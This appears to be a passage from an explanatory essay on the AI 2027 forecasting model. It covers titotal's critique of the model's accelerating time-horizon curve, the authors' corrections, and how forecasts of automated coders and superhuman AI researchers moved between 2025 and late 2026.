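Lifland's target was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference changes the forecast date by only eight months if doubling times shrink, by more than two years if they stay constant, and by about eight years if they lengthen. The curve with shrinking doubling times reaches infinity before the curve with constant ones reaches Jurkovic's target in December 2028.

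The forecast also depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, Lifland's 10-year target is reached in June 2029. If each takes 15% less, it is reached in July 2027. The original model fixed the rate at 10%, with no uncertainty range.

A forecaster who assumes that doubling times shrink has therefore mostly determined the forecast date before specifying how capable a superhuman coder must be. This is a problem only if the assumption is poorly supported. If each doubling of task length does get easier at the assumed rate, the exact capability required shouldn't affect the date much.

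### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One complaint was that the date of the singularity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With the central settings, the singularity comes after 45 months whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

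titotal also thought the authors had given little reason to prefer this curve to the countless others that grow faster than an exponential. A recent speed-up could just as well be a one-time change, and an AI trained on existing text might find long projects especially hard, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks. Another of the authors' arguments pointed the wrong way. They had suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after training, and that correcting for this would make the acceleration look stronger. titotal showed that earlier release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, so the correction would tend to weaken the acceleration. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

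When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, with the central settings and AI's help with research included, the shrinking-doublings curve also didn't match METR's historical measurements. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

Even a good fit to the data would not have settled the forecast. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's data, and they fitted almost equally well. In one, each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last, and the time horizon reaches infinity before 2030. In the other, the logarithm of the horizon is a quadratic function of time, and the horizon in 2030 is a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by discounting some of the data, and their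 dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. On this view, the published ranges were much too narrow because they included uncertainty about many parameters but very little about the form of the model.

### What the authors conceded, changed and defended

Lifland had begun changing the model before the critique appeared. In May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson, he treated the rate at which doubling times shrink as uncertain and let the shrinking begin at longer horizons instead of always at the start. Together these changes made the time-horizon method's median later by about six months. Taking better account of diminishing returns to research made it later by 13 months.

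titotal's critique uncovered a further mistake in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research between 2025 and the arrival of a superhuman coder. The central settings started with AI making progress 1.1 times as fast and ended with 8.5 times. Halfway there, the code gave about 3.1 times, but Lifland had intended about 1.9. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In a detailed reply in late 2025, they calculated that all the corrections together moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

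They also accepted that a widely shared graph on the *AI 2027* website had not come from the model. Each doubling on the graph was meant to take 15% less time than the one before, and they later found that a bug had made the curve even steeper in 2025. They agreed that the RE-Bench step of the second method had added little.

They continued to defend the shape of the curve, and even decided that 45% had been too low. Their main argument was that an AI much better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. This means its reliability would never fall below the chosen success rate, not that its ability would be unlimited. If such an AI takes a finite amount of effective compute to build, the horizon has to reach infinity at that point. Lifland compared it to human engineers sped up 100 times, who would nearly always finish within the time allowed for an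 ordinary engineer, however long the task.

This is a better argument for an eventual asymptote than for doublings that already shrink by 10% at a horizon of 15 minutes. Growth could stay close to exponential for years and bend upward only near the end. The authors considered that possible but unlikely. Lifland intuitively expected the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what the formula implied, his estimates suggested that the formula was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because he couldn't find an equally simple formula that fitted his estimates better.

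The AI 2027 team answered the nanosecond test by tying the doubling time to AI's current ability. If the horizon were only 15 nanoseconds, AI would be at a much earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. With the central settings, the next doubling would take about 16 years instead of 4.5 months. This answers the complaint about the starting point well, but the model remains just as insensitive to the target, since all the targets still lie shortly before the asymptote.

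Correcting the code also made the shrinking-doublings curve fit METR's past measurements quite well, but it made the constant-doublings curve fit the earliest ones worse. The authors said the improved fit was largely luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

Their disagreement with titotal was partly about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on forecasts that lack strong theoretical or empirical support. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to make some assumption about when AI will transform the job market. Lifland thought intuition combined with a flawed model was better than intuition alone.

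### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, including an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff, and a superhuman AI researcher, which also makes the company's human researchers obsolete. A superhuman AI researcher needs "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them.

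The new model kept the accelerating time horizon. In its central setting, each doubling requires 8% less progress than the last, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The infinite series of doublings therefore requires 12.5 times as much progress as the next doubling alone, compared with 10 times under the old rule. With the 5.5-month doubling time the authors then used, the whole series would finish in about 69 months if effective compute kept growing at its current pace. Slower growth in chips and staff would delay that date, and AI that sped up research would bring it forward.

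According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this setting alone could change the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of both *AI 2027* and the new model, reported a smaller effect. With his other settings unchanged, switching to constant doublings delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, constant doublings gave 2030, so a faster trend could give almost the same date as his original forecast without a singularity.

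Other assumptions affected the forecast date for the superhuman coder at least as much as shrinking doubling times did. With central settings, the old model gave January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gave December 2031, even though its doubling times also shrank. About two of the nearly five extra years came from expecting less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrived. Revising the estimates of how the time horizon grows, assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, and treating experiments as a limit on research each added about another year.

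The model allows a second singularity once AI has fully automated research, because better research taste speeds up research, which in turn improves research taste. In *AI 2027*'s forecast, each doubling of this speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's central case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% more time than the last, but in 38% of simulations each takes less.

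Thomas Kwa built METR's simpler model partly to check whether conclusions like these depended on the accelerating horizon. It has 8 settings instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. In the model, AI can do a rising share of research tasks as effective compute grows, but never all of them, and the pace is limited by how fast people do the rest. Software efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential, so there is no singularity. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and in most simulations software becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. Kwa's settings were educated guesses, and 99% automation is not the same milestone as a superhuman coder. But his result shows that a model can forecast enormous changes within a decade without a singularity.

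### The forecast returns to 2027

Early in 2026, AI progress seemed slower than the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They estimated that AI was helping researchers only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted for that point.

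Then the forecasts began to move earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

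By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described two "huge weaknesses" in the method: nobody knew which horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder, and people strongly disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate. titotal had made a similar argument a year earlier.

They therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift forecast, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, so the forecast date for an automated coder is May 2028. The five-month figure relied partly on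 surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate their gains. But the three methods gave similar dates, and the uplift method depended much less on whether the curve accelerated.

In November METR judged that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least that size by November. The forecasters now all expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

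They reached the new date in several ways. If research taste kept improving at its recent pace, without accelerating further, they projected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helped them along an exponential, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated.

Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulations from their own model in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of about 1.2 times in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth in AI's contribution. This filtering works well if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong, but a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt its structure. They looked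 for the source of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and thought much of the sudden change was a late response to evidence they should have taken seriously months before. The authors' calculation also depends on METR's central estimate. A speed-up near the bottom of METR's range would have differed much less from the August forecasts.

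### Whether events have vindicated the curve or the date

The original curve, with the central settings of April 2025 and no help from AI, can be compared with actual progress over the next 20 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the 80% horizon would have reached about 12 hours by November 2026, and the next doubling would have taken about 2.5 months. With constant doublings of 4.5 months, it would have reached about 5.5 hours. By then the best 50% horizon had reportedly reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. If 80% horizons were still five to seven times shorter than 50% horizons, as they were for earlier models, the best 80% horizon was about six to eight hours.

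The estimate lies between the two curves, somewhat closer to the one with constant doubling times. Including AI's help with research would raise both predictions and make the curve with shrinking doubling times fit worse. METR has changed its tasks and its estimates are uncertain, so this doesn't rule out an accelerating trend, but it gives no particular support to doubling times that shrink by 10%.

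The idea behind the curve has better support for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that on these tasks, AI has already reached the stage where each doubling of the 50% horizon is easier than the last. An AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can work on such a task for almost any length of time. The same article observes that poor judgement and unnoticed mistakes still hold AI back on many other tasks, so this is weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

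Lifland's central forecasts show how far the date has moved. The first two come from the time-horizon method, the third from the new model and the last two from his overall judgement.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | February 2029 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
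| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

The forecasts use different milestones, so their dates aren't strictly comparable. The return to 2027 is also only a revised prediction of something that hasn't happened yet, so it can't show that the earlier date was right, especially since the same group made both forecasts.

The original model assumed that AI would speed up research substantially before it could replace the researchers, and this now looks like the best part of the model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up from AI in November 2026 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They had sharply reduced this effect in December 2025, and METR's findings suggest that they reduced it too much. This assumption is separate from the shrinking doubling times, which would apply even if AI gave researchers no help.

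If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the scenario's date will have been roughly right, but that won't confirm the curve, because the authors' extrapolation of research taste gives the same year with no further acceleration.
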